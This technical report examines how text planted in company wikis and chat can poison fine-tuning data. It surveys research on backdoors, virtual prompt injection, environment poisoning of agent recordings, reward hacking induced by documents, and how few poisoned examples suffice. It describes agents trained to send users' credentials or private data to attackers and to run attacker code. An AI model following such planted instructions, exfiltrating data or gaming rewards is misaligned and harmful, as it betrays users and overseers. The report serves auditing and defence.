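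An incoming webhook is a web address through which software posts messages to one channel. Anyone who has the address can post without logging in. The address contains a secret, and Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks* tells developers not to share it online. Sixt's *Slack webhook security* reports that when the car-rental company's engineers added webhook addresses to their scanner for leaked secrets, they saw at once that nobody in the company considered the addresses sensitive. If a developer has saved a webhook address in a code repository, everyone who can read the repository can write to the channel, and an auditor who checks only Slack will miss them.

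Customer tickets reach the wiki or chat in a similar way when a bot copies each new ticket into a channel or turns a resolved one into a help page. Anyone who can open a ticket then has write access to that source.

An account in one product can also give a user rights in another. Wilcox (2024) wrote in a forum question that, by default, Jira users on his site could create Confluence spaces but ordinary Confluence users could not. If the connector copies every space it can find, a Jira user could therefore add a whole new source to the dataset.

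AI agents can now write to internal sources too. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing SharePoint tools in Work IQ* announced more than 60 SharePoint operations for agents, including creating content. Microsoft's own SharePoint assistant is limited to the permissions of the person using it, so it can't edit a page that the person couldn't. But that limit doesn't control where the agent's text comes from. An agent working for a senior manager has the manager's permissions even when it is summarising an email from a stranger.

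*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat AI models with authorised access as possible insiders, because the models can do harm deliberately or by mistake. The memo is about government agencies, and most of the deliberate misbehaviour it cites comes from controlled tests. The point about access also applies to a company wiki, where an agent can pass on a planted instruction without intending harm.

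### Permissions change, but old text stays

Suppose the example company's finance department took away contractors' editing rights on 1 June 2026. An auditor who checked page 48151 on 1 September, the day of the snapshot, would find that only finance employees could edit it. But the page would still contain extension 4410, which contractor C-0291 entered on 14 March.

The relevant accounts are those that could write to the page at any time between its creation and its capture. Today's permissions would include someone who gained access in October, even though they couldn't have affected a snapshot made in September.

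A Confluence migration can change many people's access on a single day. Atlassian is moving existing sites from separate permissions to roles, and each site has a deadline. When it passes, Confluence gives a "fallback role" to everyone whose access an administrator hasn't converted. If an administrator chose Collaborator as the fallback, people who could previously only read a space might be able to edit it.

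Text can also travel in stages. Suppose a guest posts in a channel in March, the company removes the guest in April, and a bot summarises the channel on a wiki page in May. The graph had no complete path from the guest to the page on any single day, so even an auditor who checked every day's graph separately would miss the guest.

The safe method is to build one graph with every arrow that has existed since the oldest source on the path was created. This gives too many writers, because it includes paths whose steps couldn't have happened in the right order. The auditor can then check the order for the paths that look important.

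### The audit, step by step

1. **List the sources.** The auditor takes them from the dataset's provenance record, because a project plan may omit attachments, comments and pages displayed inside other pages. Each source gets a creation date and a capture date.

2. **Resolve the permissions.** For every source, the auditor expands groups, teams, roles, user classes and sharing links into accounts. Confluence has a trap for anyone who automates this. Its programming interface leaves out restrictions that a page inherits, so a script has to check the parent pages too, as Atlassian's *Confluence Get Page Restrictions API doesn't display inherited restrictions* explains. Since only viewing restrictions are inherited, a script that skips this check will list too many writers, which is the safer mistake. For a single puzzling case, sites on the Premium plan have a report showing whether the page,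 the space or the product allows or blocks a given user.

3. **Add the indirect routes.** This means listing webhooks, channel email addresses, installed apps, ticket feeds and AI agents, then asking who can put text into each. It is the slowest step, because the answers are in several systems and some are only in the heads of the people who set them up.

4. **Replay the audit logs.** Starting from today's permissions, the auditor undoes each logged change in reverse order until reaching the page's creation date. If the log records that someone left a group but never that they joined it, entries may be missing. Logs often go back only months, while a wiki page may be ten years old. For the gap, the auditor should assume the widest access that the company's settings plausibly allowed.

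5. **Test with ordinary accounts.** The auditor creates a test employee, contractor and guest, and tries to save a harmless marked sentence in a sample of sources. A trial run of the connector then shows whether the sentence would have reached the dataset. If 100 random attempts all match the computed answer, the error rate is probably below 3%, by the same rule of three that applies to checking matched texts. The auditor removes the sentences before the real snapshot.

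A successful test proves that a route is open, but testing can't replace the third and fourth steps, because a failed test proves only that the account couldn't use that route on that day.

### Who can read and who could have written: Copilot Tuning

Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning has detailed rules about who may read a model's training data, so it is a good place to look for similar rules about who could have written that data.

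In Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, the user who tunes a model selects content in SharePoint. The system copies that content into a snapshot and records its access lists at that moment. It also leaves out files that the model's intended users can't read, and Microsoft advises customers to treat each model as a copy of its training data.

In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) set out the principle that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to train it. They draw a graph that connects each document to the people and groups with permission to read it. A safe combination is a biclique, a set of documents and a set of people in which every person can read every document. Finding the largest biclique takes a lot of computation, so they use a shortcut. For each access list in the data,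 they collect all the documents that everyone on the list can read, then add anyone else who can read them all. They then pick the combination with the most connections.

Let $R(d)$ be the people who can read document $d$ and $W(d)$ the people who could have written to it. For a model trained on a set of documents $D$,

$$\text{permitted users} \subseteq \bigcap_{d \in D} R(d), \qquad \text{possible writers} = \bigcup_{d \in D} W(d).$$

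As documents are added to the training data, the set of people permitted to use the model can only shrink, while the set of people who can write to that data grows or stays the same. If a model is trained on 1,000 files, each with two editors and none shared, 2,000 people can write to its training data, even if only five may use the model. Restricting who may use a model therefore doesn't restrict who can write to its training data.

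Microsoft's 2026 documentation describes no control based on who could have written the data. The guide for administrators covers who may tune, which base models they may use, where the snapshot is stored and when it is deleted. The overview adds that sensitivity labels can apply during tuning, but those labels concern secrecy, and a contractor may have edited even a highly confidential file. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the saved access lists include editing rights. If they do, they might help an investigator, but they would cover only the day of tuning.

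Chandra (2025), in *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning*, promises that nobody can see the contents of files while the system ingests and processes them. This protects confidentiality, but it also means that nobody will spot planted text at that stage. By default, every licensed user in an eligible organisation can tune a model, although one of Microsoft's pages describes the people who control training as "typically administrators". Unless an administrator restricts this setting, a junior employee could write a file and also choose it as training data.

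Microsoft's FAQ on responsible use recommends "appropriate restrictions on access to modify training data", along with validation and regular audits, and gives data poisoning as a reason. Customers have to do this work themselves. They need to start well before tuning, because restricting a folder just before the snapshot doesn't remove what people have already written there.

According to a Microsoft notice republished in itelio's *Updates to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio*, Microsoft planned to pause Copilot Tuning by 20 August 2026 and rebuild it in Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents. A preview was planned from September and general release from December. The new version could add a control on who can write to the sources used for tuning.

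### Integrity labels and Biba's rule

The audit produces a list of possible writers for each source. To use it in a pipeline, a company can turn it into an integrity label, a mark on data saying how far its writers are trusted. The example company might use four levels:

| Label | Writers |
|---|---|
| 3 | People the company has made responsible for that content |
| 2 | Other employees |
| 1 | Contractors, guests, bots and AI agents |
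| 0 | People outside the company, and unknown writers |

Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the American research organisation MITRE, worked out rules for such labels in the 1970s. Military computer systems already had rules to stop secrets from flowing down to people with a lower clearance. Biba's concern was the opposite, untrustworthy data flowing up. In his strict policy, nobody may write to data with a higher integrity level than their own. A wiki run that way would no longer be open. His low-water-mark policy for data allows the edit but lowers the label of whatever the person changed. For a training example $x$ whose writers $w$ have trust levels $i(w)$,

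$$I(x) = \min_{w \in \text{writers}(x)} i(w).$$

The writers have to include people who only deleted text. If a contractor removes the "not" from "Do not pay an invoice without a purchase order", every remaining word is someone else's, so a label based on those words would miss the edit.

Under this rule, labels fall easily and never rise. A page that a contractor once edited stays at level 1 even after the payroll manager corrects it. Contractors, guests and bots hold about 13% of the example company's accounts. If writers were drawn at random from all accounts, a page with $n$ writers would have at least one from this group with probability $1 - 0.87^n$, which is about half for five writers and three-quarters for ten. Real editing isn't random, and a single bot could edit most of the wiki in a night. The 13% also leaves out the employees at level 2, most of whom are low-privilege too.

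That calculation requires records of who wrote each page. Without them, the company has to count everyone who could have written the page, so one guest with editing rights to a space lowers the result for every page in it.

The caution in Biba's rule is justified, but the rule does little to help the company choose data. When nearly everything has a low label, the label no longer separates a useful recovery guide from a page nobody has read since a guest created it.

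### Raising a label by review

In 1987 the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson published a model based on how businesses protect their accounts. A business doesn't trust an invoice from outside just because it has arrived. A clerk must follow a set procedure before entering it in the books, and different people order the goods and approve the payment.

Clark and Wilson divide data into unconstrained items, which may contain anything, and constrained items, which the organisation vouches for. Only a certified procedure may turn one into the other, and it must either produce a valid result or reject the input. Applied to fine-tuning, wiki text is unconstrained and an approved training example is constrained. The company would need five things:

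- a written procedure for each kind of page, saying what the reviewer checks and against what
- a list of who may carry out which procedure on which space
- a rule that nobody approves text they wrote, and that the people who carry out a procedure can't change it
- a log of every decision, with the hash of the text that the reviewer approved
- a final check that every example in the dataset has an approval whose hash matches

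The hash ties an approval to one exact text. If somebody edits the page afterwards, the new revision goes back to its writers' label. For question-and-answer pairs, the reviewer should compare the finished pair with the source passage before approving it, because the model that wrote the pair may have changed a number.

Both models can be applied to the 30,000 selected pages, here divided into five invented groups of spaces. The labels assume that the company doesn't know who wrote each page, only who could have:

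| Spaces | Pages | Least trusted possible writers before capture | Biba label | Review that could raise it to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies | 900 | 15 named owners | 3 | None needed |
| Finance procedures | 2,100 | Contractors, until June | 1 | A finance owner checks accounts and numbers against the payment system |
| Engineering guides | 15,000 | Contractors and bots | 1 | An engineer runs the commands on a test machine |
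| Client projects | 6,000 | Guests | 1 | The project lead checks the page against the contract |
| Support answers | 6,000 | Customers, through the ticket bot | 0 | A support specialist reproduces the fix |

Only 900 pages, or 3%, keep the top label under Biba's rule. An audit based on today's permissions would have labelled the finance pages 2, because the contractors lost their access in June.

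Review can change these labels, but it takes time. The finance pages yield about 2,800 pairs, so at two minutes each a reviewer would need roughly 93 hours. The engineering guides yield about 20,000 pairs and would take nearly 670 hours, not counting time spent running the commands. The company could reasonably review all of the finance pairs and only those engineering pairs that contain commands, leaving the rest labelled 1. How useful a review is depends on whether the reviewer would recognise planted text, which no label can measure.

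## How does text planted in a wiki or chat change what a model does?

Planted text can reach a model by three main routes, and how a reviewer should look for it depends on the route. Engineers may use raw pages in continued pretraining, so the model learns statements and habits of wording directly from them. They may have a language model rewrite the pages as question-and-answer pairs, and a planted instruction may steer the rewriting. Or an AI agent may read the text during a task, and engineers may later train a model on a recording of the agent's actions.

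Contractor C-0291's extension number could reach the model by any of these routes. An instruction addressed to the model could too, but its effect is harder to predict because a model can learn that an instruction exists without learning to follow it.

### Training as a hidden standing instruction

Most workplace assistants run with a system prompt, a standing instruction that software adds to every conversation. In 2023 Jun Yan and colleagues showed that a few training examples can make a model behave as if it had such an instruction, an attack they named virtual prompt injection.

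They picked a subject and an instruction about it, such as to describe a certain politician negatively. A language model answered questions on the subject with the instruction attached. Yan and colleagues then deleted the instruction and kept the questions and answers as training pairs. If $v$ is the deleted instruction, the attacker wants a trained model with

$$p_{\theta'}(a \mid q) \approx \begin{cases} p(a \mid q, v) & \text{if } q \text{ is about the chosen subject} \\ p(a \mid q) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

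Fifty-two such pairs, 0.1% of the training data, raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) similarly describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. An investigator can't find this instruction by reading the system prompt. It may not be in the training data either, since Yan's pairs contained only the answers that the instruction had produced.

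Yan and colleagues wrote the finished pairs themselves, which a wiki editor normally can't do.

### Raw pages in continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, the model trains on the text of page 48151 almost unchanged, and each training step makes the digits 4410 slightly more likely to follow a phrase about supplier bank details. If enough steps have this effect, the model associates the subject with the number and can give it in reply to a question worded quite differently from the page.

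An instruction goes through the same training. Suppose the contractor adds a line telling the company's assistant to approve one supplier's invoices without a purchase order. Training rewards the model for predicting that line, not for obeying it, so the model might recite the rule when asked and still demand a purchase order. But a model acting as the company's assistant predicts what that assistant would write, and a page about the assistant's behaviour is evidence of what it would write. Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model's behaviour changes because of facts in its training data that the prompt doesn't mention.

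*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an early Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, isolated this effect. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one set of documents about a fictional world in which Claude often does this, and another about a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed the behaviour without giving examples of it. The largest model hacked its reward on 4.7% of test tasks before training, 9.1% after training on the first set and 3.5% after training on the second. For a separate Haiku model, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. One other model in the series showed no increase, and the team doesn't know why.

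Description alone can change behaviour, but these changes were a few percentage points and took a great deal of text. The team trained the model three times over on 149.9 million tokens of documents about a reward-hacking Claude. If the example company's 30,000 selected pages average 700 tokens, they total 21 million. The team also tried realistic post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. It removed the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that grade the model's code, and left only slight increases in ordinary reward hacking.

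In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reported a much more durable effect in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison meant to make an agent run an attacker's program whenever a certain piece of text appeared. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

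They wrote the poison in two ways. One set of documents consisted of transcripts in which an assistant met the trigger and ran the program. The other stated the rule as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as changelogs and forum answers. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the program at least once in 32 attempts:

| Trigger | Rule stated in prose | Behaviour shown in transcripts |
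|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that a user's own request would contain | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| An odd string of characters | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Prose worked better than transcripts, even though the transcripts looked far more like the agent's eventual work. Hu, Hu and colleagues suggest that transcripts teach a way of replying, which later clean conversations overwrite. They suggest that prose teaches something closer to a fact, which clean conversations don't contradict when they show the agent how to use its tools.

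This may also explain why the reward-hacking effects faded and the backdoor didn't. Ordinary post-training includes many tasks on which a model earns its reward by doing the work properly, so it directly discourages a general habit of cheating. But it is very unlikely to include the one situation in which a backdoor applies. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a similar division. Models were trained on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then on tasks they could cheat at. They described reward hacking favourably but still became broadly misaligned, because the documents had not broken their existing association between cheating and bad conduct in general. Documents steered later learning predictably when they added a new association, but unpredictably when they had to override an old one.

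On this evidence, a wiki page arguing that the assistant should reveal passwords would have to overcome a lot of earlier training. The rule about one supplier's invoices would be easier to plant, because the model's earlier training didn't cover that supplier.

We can't use the 92.7% to estimate the odds that a single planted wiki page would change a model's behavior, though. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the models saw about 500,000 poisoned documents, and they saw them during pretraining. A company that fine-tunes a model starts after pretraining and uses far less text.

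How firmly a model learns a false statement also depends on the documents around it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on machine-written documents that supported invented facts. They then asked questions several steps removed from each fact, challenged the models about it, and compared the models' internal representations of invented and true facts. The invented facts often behaved like real knowledge. Those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle, but a false extension number would not contradict such knowledge.

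*Believe It or Not* also started with poor documents and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with one another and state the fact directly helped most to implant it. Making them more realistic helped much less, even when the originals contained unfilled placeholders. Changing how credible the sources appeared also made little difference, so the paper gives no reason to expect a model to discount a guest's note because the finance director's page looks more official.

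Agreement between documents can also protect a company. If forty other finance pages give the correct extension, the contractor's page is the outlier. But internal wikis have many subjects that only one or two pages cover, and those subjects lack this protection.

Pages about the assistant itself may have a wider effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models then went through identical fine-tuning but ended up with different values, depending on which specification their documents had described. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, along with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced Claude's misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. Both teams used large sets of deliberately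 chosen documents, whereas a company's wiki might have only a dozen pages on what its assistant does. Those pages are still worth reading before training.

Real wikis also mix descriptions of behaviour with examples of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained models on about 4,600 documents for each implanted belief, with manual checks that the generated worlds focused on what the authorities rewarded and not on AI models acting on it. Otherwise a model could have imitated the behaviour, and the experiment could not have distinguished imitation from reasoning. An internal chat archive does not separate the two. It may contain the rule for handling invoices, staff complaints about the rule, and fifty pasted conversations in which the old assistant broke it. Imitation was the weaker effect in Hu, Hu and colleagues' work, but their models were trained at length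 on clean conversations after the poisoned data. A company that trains on its chat archive last has no later stage to remove the imitation.

### Pages that a model rewrites

When a language model writes the training pairs, the contractor's own words may never reach the dataset. A false statement still passes through, because the conversion model is prompted to be faithful to the page. For example, pair 27,314 repeats the 4410 given on page 48151.

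An instruction on the page can also change how the conversion model does its task. The model receives the prompt and the page as one run of tokens, and it may treat a sentence on the page as part of the prompt. This is called prompt injection. The model might then write an answer that the page doesn't support, or add a recommendation to every answer it writes from that page. As in virtual prompt injection, the finished pair would show the instruction's effect but not the instruction itself, so someone who reads only the pairs would see a fluent but wrong answer. The damage is normally limited to the pairs made from that page, an average of one and a third per page, unless the engineers convert several pages in one input.

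Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the general danger in *Rapid Poison*. They studied a pipeline for training safety classifiers in which a model writes training examples, and text planted in that model's inputs changed the trained classifier.

The conversion model could also be the source of the poison. A company might use this year's assistant, which might have learned something from a planted page, to write answers for next year's training set. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether poison survives that step. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. They then had the poisoned model answer ordinary questions and measured the share of answers that contained the poison, which they call the infection rate.

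Existing attacks almost never get planted content into a model's answers to ordinary questions. A model that repeated a false mathematical fact in every direct test included it in only 0.22% of its answers to ordinary questions. Virtual prompt injection succeeded in 86% to 98.5% of tests on the poisoned model, but its infection rate was 0.02% or less. The rates are low because ordinary questions rarely involve the poisoned subject. At most 0.24% did in the question sets examined.

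The Virus Infection Attack changes where the poison sits in the original training data. Instead of adding separate poisoned examples, the attacker places the poison inside answers to unrelated questions, so the model learns to bring it up whatever the subject. The infection rates rose enormously:

| Aim of the poison | Ordinary poisoned answers | Virus Infection Attack, most infectious version |
|---|---|---|
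| Praise for a politician | 0.20% | 85.64% |
| A false mathematical fact | 0.22% | 62.38% |
| A recommendation of one company | 0.06% | 87.82% |

Several backdoors that had worked almost every time in the poisoned model worked only about half the time once Liang and colleagues spread them this way, and versions with better-disguised text spread less. Mixing the two kinds of example restored the success rate in the poisoned model, but the team doesn't guarantee equally high success in the next model.

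The failure of existing attacks to spread is less reassuring for a company. Those attacks failed because general questions cover so many topics, while questions about a company's own business are concentrated on fewer. Finance procedures make up 7% of the example company's selected pages, and a large part of those may concern suppliers. Poison about supplier payments would therefore be relevant to a far larger share of questions than poison about a politician was in a general question set.

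The alarming result doesn't apply directly either. Liang and colleagues controlled 2% of the finished training examples, and their poisoned model answered without a source page. A conversion model that is given page 48151 has a text to follow, which probably keeps its output closer to the subject. Their experiment most closely matches a company that has its existing assistant answer staff questions without a source page and saves the replies for training.

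### Agents that read while software records them

Companies increasingly train agents on recordings of other agents. A strong model, the teacher, carries out tasks while software records each input and action. A filter keeps the recordings that look successful, and engineers train a smaller, cheaper student model to take the same actions in the same situations.

Planted text can enter the training data through pages the teacher reads. Suppose the teacher is learning to process invoices in the example company and opens page 48151, where a contractor has added an instruction to copy the supplier's details to an outside address. If the teacher follows it, the recording contains the page, the extra action and a correctly processed invoice. The filter keeps the recording because the task was completed. The student then learns to copy the details as part of processing an invoice.

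The contractor can do this without access to the training data. The page doesn't have to be among the 30,000 that the engineers selected, because anything the teacher can open during a recorded task can end up in the dataset. An auditor who lists only the selected pages will miss pages that entered the dataset this way.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), most of them at the workplace software company ServiceNow, compared this route with two better-known ones. They tested agents on τ-Bench, where an agent uses tools to serve simulated customers, and WebArena, where it completes tasks on websites. In both tests, the malicious action was sending a user's private information to the attacker's server.

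In the first threat model, direct poisoning, the attacker supplies finished recordings. In the second, the attacker publishes a base model that already has a backdoor, and the company fine-tunes it on clean data. In the third, environment poisoning, the attacker plants text in a tool's output or a web page that the teacher model reads.

| Threat model | τ-Bench: poisoned share → success | WebArena: poisoned share → success |
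|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning | 2.5% → 97.1% | 1% → 99.1% |
| Backdoored base model | 50% before clean training → above 90% after it | 25% before clean training → 100% after it |
| Environment poisoning | 5% → 100% | 2.3% → 91.65% |

The poisoned students also became better at their legitimate tasks. After fine-tuning with environment poisoning, the student completed 44% of τ-Bench tasks, up from 23% before, because most of the recordings were good training data. A company that tested only whether the new agent did its job would have seen an improvement.

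Environment poisoning is the closest of the three to planting text in a wiki. Boisvert and colleagues trained the student on recordings containing planted text, then used the same text as the trigger and counted how often the student followed it. An agent may follow such text without any poisoned training, so they also tested the student beforehand. It followed the text in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. After the training, it did so almost every time. This is a serious worsening of an existing weakness, but it differs from a backdoor that a harmless phrase sets off. The difference may matter less on a wiki, because the planted page can stay up after training for the student to read.

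The attack also depends on the teacher. If software records $N$ tasks, the number of poisoned recordings in the dataset is roughly

$$n = N \times r \times f \times k,$$

where $r$ is the share of tasks in which the teacher opens the planted page, $f$ is how often it follows the instruction there, and $k$ is the share of those recordings that the filter keeps. Take 4,000 tasks, with the page open in 5% of them and a filter that keeps 80%. A teacher that follows the instruction one time in five leaves 32 poisoned recordings. One that follows it seven times in ten leaves 112.

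In the direct-poisoning test on τ-Bench, also with about 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 made the attack succeed 1% of the time, and 100 made it succeed 97% of the time. At that threshold, one of the hypothetical teachers would produce too few poisoned examples for the attack to work reliably, and the other would produce enough. The threshold might be different for their planted text, but a teacher that resists prompt injection clearly protects the student as well. The filter gave less protection in the WebArena experiment. One model named the goal of each recording and another judged whether the steps made sense, but enough poisoned recordings got through for the attack to work.

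Planted text is more dangerous when the model is a coding agent, because coding agents routinely run commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security article, discusses how poisoned post-training datasets and model checkpoints can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. An engineering wiki contains many commands that an agent might copy, so a company that records coding agents at work should count the wiki as part of the agents' training data.

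### How closely a wiki editor controls the training example

Continued pretraining gives the contractor the most control over the training text, because the model trains on the sentence as written, apart from cleaning and the removal of duplicates. The contractor has much less control over what the model does with that sentence, especially if the company later trains the model on good question-and-answer pairs about the same subject.

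An editor loses most of that control when a conversion model rewrites the text into question-and-answer pairs. The editor can still choose the fact, but the model determines the question, the wording of the answer and whether the sentence is used at all. A successful prompt injection would give the editor some control back while the model and its prompt stay the same. An editor who can't see the prompt or the finished pairs would have to guess what to write and couldn't check the result.

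When a student model is trained on recordings of a teacher agent, an editor controls only text that the teacher reads. The teacher produces the action that the student learns, and a filter can still discard the recording. But if the attack works, the student learns to take a particular action in a particular situation, which is much closer to what an attacker wants than a sentence that the model may or may not act on.

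Chat can give a low-privilege writer more control than any wiki page. Some pipelines use a question from a support channel and its reply as a training pair, without rewriting either. A contractor who answers questions in that channel therefore writes the exact answers the model will learn to give. Yan and colleagues in 2023, and Boisvert and colleagues in their direct-poisoning test, gave themselves nearly the same control, so their success rates are more relevant to the support channel than to the wiki.

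## How many planted texts does it take?

A contractor's answers in a support channel can become training examples word for word, but a single answer may not be enough to change the model. In experiments on simple behaviours, 50 to 250 planted texts were enough, and the number needed hardly rose when researchers added more clean text. More complicated behaviours took anywhere from about a thousand texts to many times that number.

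### Counts and percentages

Early experiments used small datasets, which made it hard to tell whether the number or the share of poisoned examples mattered. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models on about 5,000 examples. When 100 of these were poisoned, or about 2%, a model with 3 billion parameters labelled nearly all negative texts as positive if they mentioned James Bond. To match this in the example company's 40,000 pairs, an attacker would need 800 poisoned pairs if the share matters, but only 100 if the number does.

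Work on pretraining mostly assumed that an attack's success depended on the share of the training data that was poisoned. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, and three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after clean post-training. The simplest attack, which made the model write gibberish, lasted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. But 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, so if the share determines success, large models would be much harder to poison.

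### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

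Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict and equals $e^{L/T}$ for a text of $T$ tokens with total loss $L$. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

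With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. For the 600-million-parameter model on its standard dataset, they made up 0.0035% of the text, a share more than 20 times larger, and the result was similar.

Souly and colleagues then tried a subtler backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned texts the model had been trained on.

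Planting the backdoor took more poisoned texts when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of texts used for a single update to the model's parameters. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text to learn the backdoor. When they filled whole batches with poisoned texts, it took about four batches of 1,024 texts. Planted wiki pages would normally be scattered across many batches, so an attacker would need fewer of them than if they were concentrated in a few.

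### Why clean text doesn't dilute a trigger

A simplified calculation shows why the amount of clean text matters so little. Suppose $k$ training texts follow a certain phrase with the attacker's words and $m$ texts follow it with the correct words. If the model gives the attacker's words probability $p$, its loss at that point is

$$L(p) = -k \log p - m \log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = k/(k+m)$. Texts without the phrase don't appear in the formula. If the phrase is a trigger found only in planted text, $m$ is zero and the best value of $p$ is 1, whether the dataset has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. The attacker still needs enough texts to move the model close to that value.

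$m$ is larger for a false statement about a subject that other pages also cover. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested this kind of competition by continuing to pretrain models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false versions of 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% this rose to 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%.

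The training text contained only these statements, and the models already knew most of the facts. A company's extension numbers would be new to the model, so it would have no earlier knowledge to contradict a false one. Only pages that give the correct extension would compete with the contractor's 4410, so a large wiki doesn't help by itself.

### Tens of examples in supervised fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For every poisoned example they included one harmful request that the model refused, and the rest were ordinary requests and answers. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the share. For $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, they fitted the formula

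$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

By this formula, the attack succeeds half the time with about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, or about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The attacker needs only three or four more examples for a dataset a hundred times larger. The formula is a rough summary, since other formulas could fit the same results. Its predicted success rate also can't exceed 86%, although one model trained with 100 poisoned examples in 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests.

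That model refused every harmful request when no phrase was added, and 93% when a similar phrase replaced the trigger. It answered 75% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 95% for the original Llama. But a model fine-tuned without any poison scored 50%, so a company comparing the two fine-tuned models would have preferred the poisoned one.

Souly and colleagues repeated the German backdoor attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and at each size the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The harmful-request backdoor took more examples on GPT-3.5-turbo than on Llama. They couldn't establish why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains the model.

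The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. On GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Two companies training on identical data could therefore face quite different risks if one used a higher learning rate.

The attack was most effective when poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. When they came at the end, 100 or more still worked at a constant learning rate, but they did little if the rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training runs. The results for poison at the beginning are harder to interpret, because Souly and colleagues report that 20 examples worked there but not at the end, yet elsewhere describe early poison as mostly ineffective. Most companies shuffle their training examples, which spreads any poisoned ones evenly.

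These fine-tuning runs used each example once, while companies often make several passes over their data. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, most of the change in the larger models came between the third and sixth passes, so repetition may lower the number of texts an attacker needs. Neither experiment shows whether 30 texts used three times have the same effect as 90 used once.

### Behaviours that need more

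In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) taught a coding agent a more complicated behaviour. When the date in its instructions was in 2026, the agent carried out the user's request, uploaded the user's credentials in the same step and didn't mention the upload. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 161 times with different numbers of clean and poisoned examples, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

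No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the dataset. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Chance played a large part near the threshold. Four runs on the same mixture finished with almost identical training loss but had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, so an engineer watching the loss would have had no warning.

Clean examples didn't prevent the backdoor, but they helped hide it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. In a company's dataset, clean examples would nearly always be the majority.

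The thresholds differ widely between experiments:

| Behaviour | Training | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, Souly and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Not one fixed number | 50–90 |
| Sending private data from τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | 80 | 100 |
| Writing gibberish, Souly and colleagues | From scratch | 100 | 250 |
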